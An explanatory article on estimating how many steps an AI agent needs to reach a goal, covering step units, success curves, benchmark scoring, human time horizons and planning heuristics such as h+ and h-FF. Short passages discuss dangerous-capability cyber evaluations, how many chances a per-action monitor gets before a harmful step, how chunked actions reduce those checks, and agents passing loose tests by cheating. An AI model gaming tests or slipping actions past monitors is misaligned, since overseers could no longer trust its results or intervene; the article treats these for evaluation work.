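# Estimating How Many Steps an AI Agent Needs to Reach a Goal

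## What a step count measures and why safety evaluators want one

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result, and acting again. Examples include a neural network that steers a warehouse robot and a language model that repairs a server by typing commands. Such tasks usually take many actions. The number matters to organizations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), because they have to decide how long a model may keep trying before they record a failure. Full attempts cost money and can last hours, so a cheap, accurate estimate of the number of steps would save a lot of money and time.

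Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that predates language models, have computed such estimates for decades. They designed the estimates for programs that work through a formal description of the task before acting. Most of today's agents don't work this way, so it is doubtful how far the estimates apply to them.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, picks an action and gets a result, which informs its next action. A step is one action and its result. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions. A run is one attempt at the task, from the start until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the tester's limit. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the policy from the harness, the ordinary software around a model that keeps the loop going, executes the tools, stores memory and retries after errors. The same model can finish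 longer tasks in a better harness, so a step count always describes the model and harness together.

In the simplest case, the agent observes the complete state of a small world. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. The network takes in the current facts and the goal and scores the available moves. The agent makes the highest-scoring move, then repeats the process from the new state.

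A language model agent receives its observations as text. In the terminal tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the model replies with a batch of shell commands, and the harness executes them and returns the terminal output. Many models also write out some reasoning first, so *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines a step as a thought, an action and the observation that follows. Its 2,518 recorded runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench (repairs to real software), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), and the longest reach 200.

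A symbolic planner starts from a model of the task consisting of a list of facts, a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal. It searches through the states those actions could produce until it finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the sequence is carried out only after the search is finished. Well-known planners such as LAMA store every state they generate, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the task (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026, *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*).

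A planner's dead ends take computing time but add no steps to the run, because they occur inside its model of the task. An agent without such a model discovers many of its dead ends by acting, and each one adds steps. Deciding without search also has a theoretical limit. Drexler and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, a policy that picks each action from features of the state that are quick to compute cannot solve every solvable task in a class that is NP-hard (roughly, one for which nobody knows a fast general method).

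The two are less distinct than this suggests. Aichmüller and colleagues give their networks a short local search around the current state to help with each decision. Language models can weigh alternatives in their written reasoning, which uses tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but not steps. This still falls short of what a planner does. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) stresses that language models perform no explicit combinatorial search. Recent frontier models nonetheless rival the best planners on some planning benchmarks, as Drexler and colleagues acknowledge.

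### Three quantities that share a name

People say "the number of steps this task takes" and mean at least three different things.

The **minimum step count**, n*, is the length of the shortest action sequence that reaches the goal. Debnath and colleagues write it as

n* = min { |a| : g ⊆ Γ(s₀, a) }

where s₀ is the starting state, a is a sequence of actions, |a| is its length, Γ(s₀, a) is the state it leads to, and g is the set of facts the goal requires. Their smallest example has three blocks on a table and the goal of putting block a on block b. One action does it, so n* = 1. The minimum belongs to the task and is the same whoever attempts it. It can also be far larger than the description of the task suggests: the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs fits in a sentence and needs 1,023 moves.

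The **agent step count**, T, is the number of steps a particular agent takes to succeed. It varies from run to run because language model outputs are partly random and environments do not always respond the same way. If the agent never succeeds, T is infinite.

Another measure is the **budget** at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability. The success curve, F(b) = P(T ≤ b), shows the share of runs that succeed within b steps. The budget for 80% success is the smallest b at which F(b) reaches 0.8. If the curve flattens out at 0.6, no such budget exists.

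An agent can take many more steps than a task requires, as an invented example shows. A web server on a test machine won't start because its configuration file specifies a port that another program is using. The goal is a running server, and each shell command counts as one step. Someone who knew all this would need two commands, one to change the port number and one to start the server, so n* = 2. The agent knows only that the server is down. It tries to start it, reads the error log, lists the running programs, opens the wrong configuration file, edits it, tries again without success, opens the right file, changes the port and starts the server, taking nine steps in total.

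Now suppose the agent tries the task ten times. Nine runs succeed, after 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 24 and 40 steps, and the tenth reaches the limit of 60 steps without succeeding. Half of the runs have succeeded by step 9, but it takes 24 steps to get to 80%. So the step count for the same agent on the same task can be 2, 9 or 24, depending on the question. The mean over the nine successes is about 14, which makes the agent look better than it is because it leaves out the run that never finished.

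Gaps of this size occur in real tasks. Huang and colleagues told two models they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped them at that cap, and recorded the smallest cap at which either model passed. They also counted the turns one of the models took without a cap.

| Task set | Smallest passing cap | Turns without a cap | Lines in the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (machine-generated) | 1 | 5 | 58 |
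| RST (machine-generated) | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (human-written) | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified (human-reviewed) | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Huang and colleagues' own tasks | 40 | 45 | 315 |

All figures are medians over the tasks that the uncapped model solved. The smallest passing cap differs slightly from n* because n* is the minimum for an agent with complete knowledge of the machine, while a capped agent still has to find things out. The cap also depends on which models the researchers tested. It is still a fair indication of how few turns would have been enough.

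No fixed factor converts one column into another. On TerminalWorld-Verified, the median run took nine turns, while the median cap was one. On the researchers' own tasks, designed so that each stage depends on what the agent discovered in the last, the two medians nearly agree. (The caps are coarse, so a value of 40 means that a model passed with 40 turns and none passed with 20.) The count also changes with the agent. Google's Gemini took a median of eight turns on 88 TMax tasks, while TMax reports an average of 16.3 for its full set. Huang and colleagues conclude that the turn count largely reflects a model's habits. After they controlled for the smallest passing cap, the uncapped count had no detectable relation to how often other models passed the human-curated tasks (rank correlation +0.06, confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26).

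### What evaluators do with the number

The most routine use of a step count is to set the budget for a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists caps on turns, tokens, time and spending as the usual ways to keep tests affordable and comparable. If the cap is too low, a failure may only mean that the run was too short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. To set a budget, an evaluator needs a point on the success curve, because the minimum step count gives at best a lower bound. In the server example, a budget equal to n* would have cut off all ten runs.

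Estimates can also help evaluators choose which tasks to run in full. An evaluator with two hundred candidate tasks and money for thirty will want the ones that test long work. Labels and turn counts are poor guides to this. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, 94% of the machine-generated tasks that the model solved took it three turns or fewer. For this kind of screening, an estimate only needs to rank the tasks roughly correctly.

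A harder use is judging how near a model is to a dangerous capability. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 stages. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI calls these stages steps, but they are milestones that may each take one action or hundreds, so a model that averages 16 is not necessarily halfway to the goal. To estimate how far it still has to go, an evaluator would want to know how many actions the remaining stages need and how often the model completes them.

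Finally, evaluators may want to know how much activity comes before a harmful outcome. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, recommends recording the number of steps until an agent's first violation, which distinguishes agents that fail immediately from those that drift into unsafe behaviour later. If the shortest route to copying a secret file off a network takes six actions, a monitor that inspects every action has at least five chances to intervene before the last one. The minimum step count is much more useful here than an average, because the fastest run gives the monitor the fewest chances to intervene, and no run can be shorter than the minimum.

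### The cost of waiting for a success

The obvious way to learn how many steps an agent needs is to run it and count. That works well while the agent succeeds often. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of runs up to and including the first success. One run always takes place, and with probability 1 − p the tester is back at the beginning. So

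E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

At p = 0.5, the first success takes two runs on average, and at p = 0.01 it takes a hundred. A hundred three-hour runs use 300 hours of agent time for a single value of T on a single task. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

An agent may also need many more runs than the average before it succeeds. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, and a tester who sees only those failures cannot tell it from an agent that never succeeds. For a success rate of p, a tester needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 299 runs in this case. Low success rates are common on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where safety evaluators most want an answer.

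Individual runs can be cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. At a success probability of 0.01, the cost is still about $1,000 per success for one model on one task, and an evaluation suite holds dozens of tasks. Time can be the tighter constraint. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 90 minutes for a single call to a model, and a run consists of many calls.

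Because p depends on the budget, the tester cannot avoid the problem by making every run short. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this figure first falls as the budget grows, because successes start to appear, and later rises, because the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. Finding the low point requires long runs. AISI calls estimating high-budget results from cheaper runs an open question and says it is developing methods to do so. Other researchers split the task at milestones, which replaces one rare overall success with a series of more frequent ones.

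### What a proxy has to get right

A proxy is any quantity that is easy to obtain and used in place of the one the evaluator cares about. Evaluators already use human working time as a proxy. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any observed agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide scatter. Other candidates come from symbolic models, trained predictors, or asking the agent. A proxy can be useful in three ways, and being good at one does not make it good at the others.

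An estimate can rank tasks correctly. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the tasks in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. Debnath and colleagues tested several scores that take little computation against the minimum step count, n*, on three kinds of puzzle, using instances small enough to solve with a brief exhaustive search. A relaxed estimate, computed from a simplified task in which every fact, once true, stays true, had an average correlation of 0.93. Counting the objects in the puzzle reached 0.66. These correlations are with the minimum step count, so they don't show what any particular agent would do.

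A proxy can rank tasks correctly and still misjudge how many steps they need. Suppose an agent needs 10, 40 and 200 steps on three tasks, and a proxy estimates 2, 5 and 9. The ranking is perfect, so an evaluator could use it to pick the longest task. But run budgets set from those estimates would stop every run before it could succeed. Rank correlation cannot detect this error because it ignores the size of the estimates.

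Or it can err in a known direction. A lower bound is an estimate h that never exceeds the minimum step count, and since no agent can beat the minimum,

h ≤ n* ≤ T

holds in every successful run of every agent, provided that the symbolic model matches the real task and all three count the same kind of step. This is the one guarantee that passes from the task to a neural network or a language model without any assumption about how it picks its actions. It suits the question of how early harm could occur, where an estimate that is too high would be the dangerous mistake. Nothing similar holds from above. A plan of 20 steps proves that 20 steps can be enough, and an agent that fails to find it may take 500 or never arrive. A lower bound can also be correct and of little use: zero is a lower bound for every task.

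## Deciding what counts as a step and when the goal is reached

The inequality h ≤ n* ≤ T holds only if all three quantities count the same kind of step, and published step counts often use different units. Researchers count commands, tool calls, model replies or tokens, and each unit gives a different number for the same run. The test for success also affects the count, because it determines which step is the last.

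### One run in nine units

Take the nine-command repair of the web server again, and suppose the agent did it in eight replies:

1. It tried to start the server (one command).
2. It read the error log and listed the running programs (two).
3. It saved a note that the port was taken.
4. It opened the wrong configuration file (one).
5. It edited that file and tried to start the server again (two).
6. It opened the right file (one).
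7. It changed the port and started the server (two).
8. It reported that the server was running.

Every reply except the last contains one tool call, a request for the harness to execute something. Each reply is 100 tokens, each tool result is 200, and the opening instructions are 1,000.

| Unit | What counts in this run | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | Shell commands | 9 |
| Actions meant to change the machine | Three attempts to start the server, two edits | 5 |
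| Tool calls | Six calls to the shell, one to save the note | 7 |
| Model turns | All replies, including the final report | 8 |
| Thoughts, actions and results, separately | 8 + 7 + 7 | 22 |
| Tokens generated | Eight replies | 800 |
| Tokens processed | Eight replies and the eight prompts before them | 17,200 |
| Milestones | Cause found, configuration corrected, server running | 3 |
| Skilled-human time | An administrator new to this machine | about 5 minutes |

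Primitive actions are the smallest operations the environment accepts, such as a key press in a game. Symbolic models use this unit, so it is the natural choice for comparing T with n*. Counting primitive actions works best where the list of possible actions is fixed. In a shell, one command can run a hundred-line script, so an agent that writes scripts will seem to need far fewer actions than one that types each line separately.

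Tool calls are easy to count from a log, but they include bookkeeping as well as work on the task. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts only the work. Its benchmark has three games in which a language model must discover hidden rules by experiment, and a step is one interaction with the game. Checking the current state, writing notes and running Python code don't count. In the game about letter sequences, every model had 50 steps, but GLM-4.5 averaged 54 tool calls and Qwen3-235b averaged 99. The rule makes the models' scores comparable by giving each model the same number of experiments. The rule would work poorly for a security test, because reading a password file changes nothing on the machine but may be the most important thing the agent does.

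Turns show how often the model gets to see a result and reconsider. They miss how much it does each time.

Researchers disagree about where a step ends, even when their logs are similar. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, treat a thought, the action that follows and its result as one iteration, and measure a run's length in iterations. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, adopt the same three-part scheme but count each part as a separate step, to keep the detail and avoid linking neighbouring events that may be unrelated. The 120 runs in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample average 23.5 iterations, which would be about 70 steps under the other definition. This conversion is rough because some thoughts lead to no action, and Majgaonkar and colleagues also count messages between an agent's internal components as actions.

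Tokens come closest to measuring cost. Bouzenia and Pradel add up the tokens in every thought, action and prompt. The prompt usually repeats the conversation so far, so later turns cost more than earlier ones. If it starts at s tokens and grows by c per turn, a run of n turns reads

sn + c·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With the server run's values (s = 1,000 and c = 300), eight turns read 16,400 tokens and sixteen would read 52,000, more than three times as many. Harnesses that shorten old history slow this growth. Either way, no single factor turns a token budget into a step budget.

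Token counts also depend on how a model writes. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats every generated token as a decision and defines a run's horizon as the total number of tokens in its actions. Its method trains models to replace recurring phrases, such as the fixed syntax of a tool call, with single new symbols. This cut Qwen3-8B's action tokens by 27% on TriviaQA, a question-answering benchmark, although the method is meant to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

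Milestones refer to outcomes, so they can be used to compare agents that take different routes. But a count of milestones doesn't show how much work lies between them, as with the 32 stages of AISI's simulated network attack.

### Several actions in one decision

Many language model agents choose one action per reply. With action chunking, the model issues several at once. In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model lists up to six actions, and the harness executes them in order until the list ends or an action is invalid. The model then makes its next decision.

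They report that the method cut the average number of decision rounds by 7.4% to 78.9%, although their results also include a smaller cut of about 5%. The baseline in each setting is the competing method that needed the fewest rounds. The largest cut, from 20.9 rounds to 4.4, was for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld's "unseen" test tasks. The number of actions there fell much less, from roughly 21 per attempt to roughly 13 to 18, because the baseline issued about one action per round and the new method issued three to four. Success also rose from 81.3% to 96.9%, which may explain part of the drop if failed attempts ran longer. In the setting with the smallest cut, from 5.5 rounds to 5.2, the baseline already issued five or six actions per round.

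An agent that makes fewer decisions may make worse ones. That same baseline succeeded on 65.6% of tasks, while the best method with one action per round reached 83.6%. Yang and colleagues warn that chunking makes the agent observe less often, which is risky where the environment is unpredictable or safety matters.

This matters to evaluators mainly because a cap on turns treats agents unequally. In twenty turns, an agent that issues one action at a time can take twenty actions, while one that issues six at a time can take up to 120. When an agent issues several actions per turn, a monitor that checks it only between turns also has fewer chances to intervene than there are actions.

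### Comparing actions with human players

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, avoids much of this trouble because each game accepts a fixed set of inputs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every input that affects the game state and leaves out reasoning, tool calls and internal retries. Restarting a level also counts, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out.

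If an agent completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score reaches its cap when the agent uses about 93% of the baseline's actions (a = h/√1.15), so an agent that uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline scores the same as one that uses half as many.

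Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count more. *VISTA* (2026) gives the score for a whole game as the smaller of two values, the weighted average of the level scores and the weighted share of levels completed. If an agent completes the first four of five levels and earns 1.15 on each, its weighted average is 11.5/15, or 76.7%, but its weighted share is 10/15, so it scores 66.7%. The final result is the mean score over all games.

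The score therefore combines efficiency with completion. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first two levels and never finishes the third scores 20%. The two scores are close, but only the first agent has a finite step count. *VISTA* also reports total actions, to separate runs with equal scores.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who had never seen the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when an even number did. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, distinguishes exploration (finding out how a game works) from execution (carrying out a strategy). The human figure includes both, while the minimum step count, n*, covers only execution because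 it assumes complete knowledge. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that uses the same formula, reports scores against both a human reference and the optimal count.

ARC Prize used to take its baseline from the second-best human. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, players could not tell the best route at the start, and an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of steps. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15. It also republished fifteen games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) dates these changes to 14 April 2026 and finds that the baselines of the republished games shifted, so earlier and later scores are not directly comparable.

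In July 2026, the highest verified score was 30.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the Semi-Private set, which is separate from the public games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A news article, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), reports 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a provider adapter.

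An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that frontier models generally play within the human range once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected even successful models to need more exploration than people.

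The step count leaves out some of the agent's work. In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra wrote its own game simulators and search programs, including a maze solver. Moves tried in such a program don't count as actions, just as a planner's dead ends don't. An agent that builds a good enough model of its task can bring T much closer to n*, but doing so takes tokens and computing time.

### Skilled-human time

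METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a person needs for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and researchers estimated the times for 21. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

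p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the geometric mean of the times humans took when they succeeded. The fit determines h and β. The model's time horizon is h, the value of t at which p is 50%. This h is unrelated to the h in the ARC formula or in a lower bound. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. With natural logarithms and an illustrative β of 0.86, the curve predicts 80% success on tasks of 22 minutes and 20% on tasks of about nine hours. The 22-minute prediction agrees with the finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

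The logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the success rate averaged over all models (R² ≈ 0.80 in the paper's text, 0.83 in a figure). The relationship is strong, but averaging removes much of the noise in any single model's results. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. They call the logistic fits for individual models fairly good, apart from a jump in success between tasks under a minute and longer ones.

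The unit also depends on who is timed. On a set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The time t also leaves out people who failed. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. If slow workers were more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short for the hard tasks, just as the mean over the nine successful server runs made the agent look better than it was.

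To locate a model's horizon, a suite needs enough tasks on which the model fails more often than it succeeds. METR's suite has few very long tasks, so METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

A model's time horizon gives a rough probability that the model will succeed at a task nobody has yet run it on, if someone can estimate how long the task would take a human. It doesn't give T or a budget, because a model with a 110-minute horizon may finish a 110-minute task in five minutes or five hours, with twenty actions or two hundred.

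### When the goal is reached

T is the number of steps until the goal test first passes, so it changes with the test. Suppose every end state that passes a strict test also passes a looser one. Then, in the same run,

T(loose) ≤ T(strict),

and the same holds for n*, because the looser test leaves more action sequences to choose from.

Coding tasks usually have several valid end states. Majgaonkar and colleagues use the reference fix only as a guide, because an agent may repair the fault in a different place. Bouzenia and Pradel count a patch from two of their agents as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests, but for RepairAgent, a person must also confirm that the patch is equivalent to the developer's own fix. If an agent wrote a patch that passes the tests at iteration 12 and an equivalent one at iteration 30, its count would be 12 under the first standard and 30 under the second.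 An agent may also pass loose tests by cheating, and the count is then the number of steps it took to cheat.

A lower bound can also be wrong when a task has several valid end states. If the web server accepted a port number on the command line, one command would be enough to get it running, but a symbolic model whose goal required a corrected configuration file would still give a minimum of two. For the bound to hold, the model's goal has to accept every end state that the real test accepts.

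Partial credit also changes when the goal counts as reached. In the server run, the agent finds the cause at command 3, corrects the right file at command 8 and has the server running at command 9. An evaluator who requires only one of these three milestones records 3 steps rather than 9. Among real benchmarks, ScienceWorld awards points for the share of subgoals completed, and *UltraHorizon* uses a language model to grade each part of the answer. Kwa and colleagues convert such scores to pass or fail at a threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

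The gap between partial and full success can be wide. In the coding runs that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied, 72–81% of the failed runs still identified the right files. Those runs have no finite step count because they failed the benchmark's own test, but they would have one if finding the files counted as success.

Finally, the step count can depend on whether the agent is told that it has succeeded. In ARC-AGI-3, the model always sees which level it is on, so it knows immediately when it has completed one. In the server run, the agent gets no such signal. It might reach the goal with its ninth command, then use a tenth to check by requesting a page from the server. A harness that tests the goal after every command would record nine steps, while one that waits for the agent to finish would record ten. With the second harness, the agent could also undo its success before the goal is tested.

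When an agent decides for itself when to stop, the length of a run partly reflects how confident the agent is. Luo and colleagues saw some models submit too early and others too late, so they tested the models both with a fixed number of experiments and with the number left to the model. When free to choose, DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls instead of 71 in a game about alien genetics, and its score rose slightly. Qwen3-235b made 25 instead of 99 in the letter-sequence game, and its score fell by 6.4 points. The step counts alone would not have shown that stopping sooner was efficient for DeepSeek-V3 but premature for Qwen3-235b.

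A larger budget also helps less when agents stop early. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed 16 to the model abandoning the task too early. The agent ended these runs itself, so they are not censored, and raising the limit would have changed nothing unless the harness had also told the model to continue.

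## Estimating the minimum number of steps from a symbolic model

In a symbolic model, the list of actions determines what counts as a step, and the goal determines when the task is over. The minimum step count, n*, therefore has one exact value. Computing it can take impractically long, so planning researchers simplify the task and solve the simplified version. Their most common simplification removes the harmful side effects of every action. This often takes little computing time and, done in the right way, gives a lower bound on n*. Depending on the task, the bound can equal n* or be less than 1% of it.

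### Writing a task down in STRIPS

The usual notation is STRIPS, named after a planner from 1971. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, define a STRIPS task by a set of facts, a set of actions, the facts that are true at the start (s₀) and the facts that the goal requires (g). Each action a has three lists. The preconditions, pre(a), must be true before the agent can take the action. The add list, add(a), holds the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list, del(a), holds those it makes false. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Taking action a in state s leads to the state

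s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The agent has reached the goal when every fact in g is true.

Suppose a truck is at A, ten packages are at B, and the goal is to have all ten at A. The model needs three kinds of action and 32 facts. Two of the facts are for the truck's position, and three are for each package, which can be at A, at B or in the truck.

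| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from x to y | Truck at x | Truck at y | Truck at x |
| Load a package at x | Truck at x, package at x | Package in truck | Package at x |
| Unload a package at x | Truck at x, package in truck | Package at x | Package in truck |

The shortest plan is to drive to B, load the ten packages, drive back and unload them, so n* = 22. No shorter plan works, because each package must be loaded and unloaded separately and the truck has to drive both ways.

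### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

A person can see the answer here, but a general program has to search for it. There are 118,098 possible arrangements of the truck and ten packages (2 × 3¹⁰). With twenty packages there are almost seven billion.

Finding n* is PSPACE-equivalent in general (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008, *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*), which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Some families of tasks, which planning researchers call domains, can be easier. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries n balls from one room to another. If the robot starts beside the balls and n is even, the minimum is 3n − 1 steps.

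Search can be slow even with a good estimate. The standard algorithm, A*, continues from the state with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps to go. If the estimate is a lower bound, A* returns a shortest plan. But Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, prove that in several common domains A* must explore an exponential number of states even when its estimate is never off by more than a small constant. They give this as a reason planners do badly on simple domains such as Gripper. Betz and Helmert (2009), in *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice*, ran A* on Gripper tasks with h+, an estimate explained below. It expanded 82 states for four balls and about ten million for sixteen. The plan for sixteen balls has only 47 steps, but the robot can fetch the balls in an enormous number of equally good orders.

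### The delete relaxation

The delete relaxation is the same task with every delete list emptied. Torralba and Croitoru (2018) summarize it in *Delete Relaxation Heuristics* as "What was once true remains true forever." In the relaxed truck task, the truck is at both A and B after its first drive, and a package in the truck is also still on the ground at B.

A relaxed plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in this simplified task, and h+ is the length of the shortest one. It is a lower bound on n* for a simple reason. Take any real plan and carry it out in the relaxed task. At every point, the relaxed state contains all the facts of the real state and perhaps some more. Preconditions only require facts to be true, never false, so extra facts cannot block an action. (A modeller who needs "the door is not locked" as a precondition adds a separate fact, "the door is unlocked".)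 The plan therefore still reaches the goal, which makes every real plan a relaxed plan too. The shortest relaxed plan cannot be longer than the shortest real one, so

h+ ≤ n*.

A relaxed plan may fail in the real task. In an example from Torralba and Croitoru, a circus performer has to get a tiger to jump and still be alive afterward. The real task takes three steps: get the tiger, tame it and have it jump. The relaxed plan skips the taming and takes two. Having an untamed tiger jump deletes the fact that the performer is alive, but the relaxation ignores deletions.

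A program can easily check whether a relaxed plan exists by applying actions that add new facts until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. If it runs out of new facts first, the real task has no solution either. The number of actions it used is a poor estimate, though, because many of them may be irrelevant to the goal.

### h-max and h-add

Bonet and Geffner describe two estimates that start by giving each fact f a cost c(f), the estimated number of steps needed to make it true. If f is true at the start, c(f) = 0. Otherwise,

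c(f) = min [1 + C(pre(a))] over all actions a that add f.

C(pre(a)) is the cost of the action's set of preconditions. In h-max, the cost of a set of facts is the highest cost of any fact in it, while in h-add it is the sum of the facts' costs. Both use C(g), the cost of the goal, as the estimate for the whole task.

To compute c(f), a program first sets it to zero for the facts true at the start and to infinity for all others. It then goes through the actions repeatedly, lowering c(f) whenever an action gives a smaller value for f, until nothing changes. Bonet and Geffner compare this to a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of facts and actions.

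For the truck, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The truck is at A and the packages are at B at the start, so these facts cost 0.
2. Getting the truck to B takes one drive and costs 1.
3. Loading a package at B needs the truck there (1) and the package there (0), so "package in truck" costs 1 + 1 = 2.
4. Unloading it at A needs the package in the truck (2) and the truck at A (0), so "package at A" costs 1 + 2 = 3.

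Each of the ten goal facts costs 3, so h-max is 3 and h-add is 30.

h-max is a lower bound on h+, and so on n*, because achieving a set of facts cannot take fewer steps than achieving its hardest member. With a thousand packages it would still be 3. Shani (2024), in *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, explains the problem in terms of layers: h-max counts rounds in which all possible actions happen at once, so ten loadings in the same round count as one.

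h-add overestimates here because it counts the drive to B ten times, once for each package. It treats the goal facts as if each needed its own separate plan. This means that h-add is never below h+, but it can be above or below n*.

### h-FF, h+ and LM-cut

The planner FF avoids the double counting by building an actual relaxed plan. Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, describes the procedure:

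1. Start with the facts true in s₀, apply every possible action at once and add the results as a new layer. Repeat until all the goal facts are present. The truck task needs three layers, in which the truck gets to B, the packages get into the truck and the packages get to A.
2. Work backwards from the goal. For each goal fact, choose an action that adds it in the layer where it first appeared. The preconditions of that action become goals for earlier layers.
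3. Stop at the start and count the chosen actions.

In the truck example, this selects ten unloadings, ten loadings and one drive. All ten loadings need the truck at B, but that is a single goal in its layer, so the drive counts once. The h-FF estimate is therefore 21.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, but its result depends on which action it chooses in step 2. Suppose an intruder needs the passwords to two accounts. One file contains both, and two other files contain one each. The procedure may choose the two single-password files and return 2 even though n* is 1, so h-FF is not a lower bound on n*.

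The shortest relaxed plan for the truck also has 21 actions, so h+ = 21. It is one step shorter than the real plan because the truck still counts as being at A after it leaves, so it does not have to drive back.

Computing h+ is NP-hard, because a program may have to find the smallest set of actions that together supply everything the plan needs. Betz and Helmert prove that, unless P = NP, no lower bound computable in polynomial time can guarantee a fixed fraction of h+ on every task.

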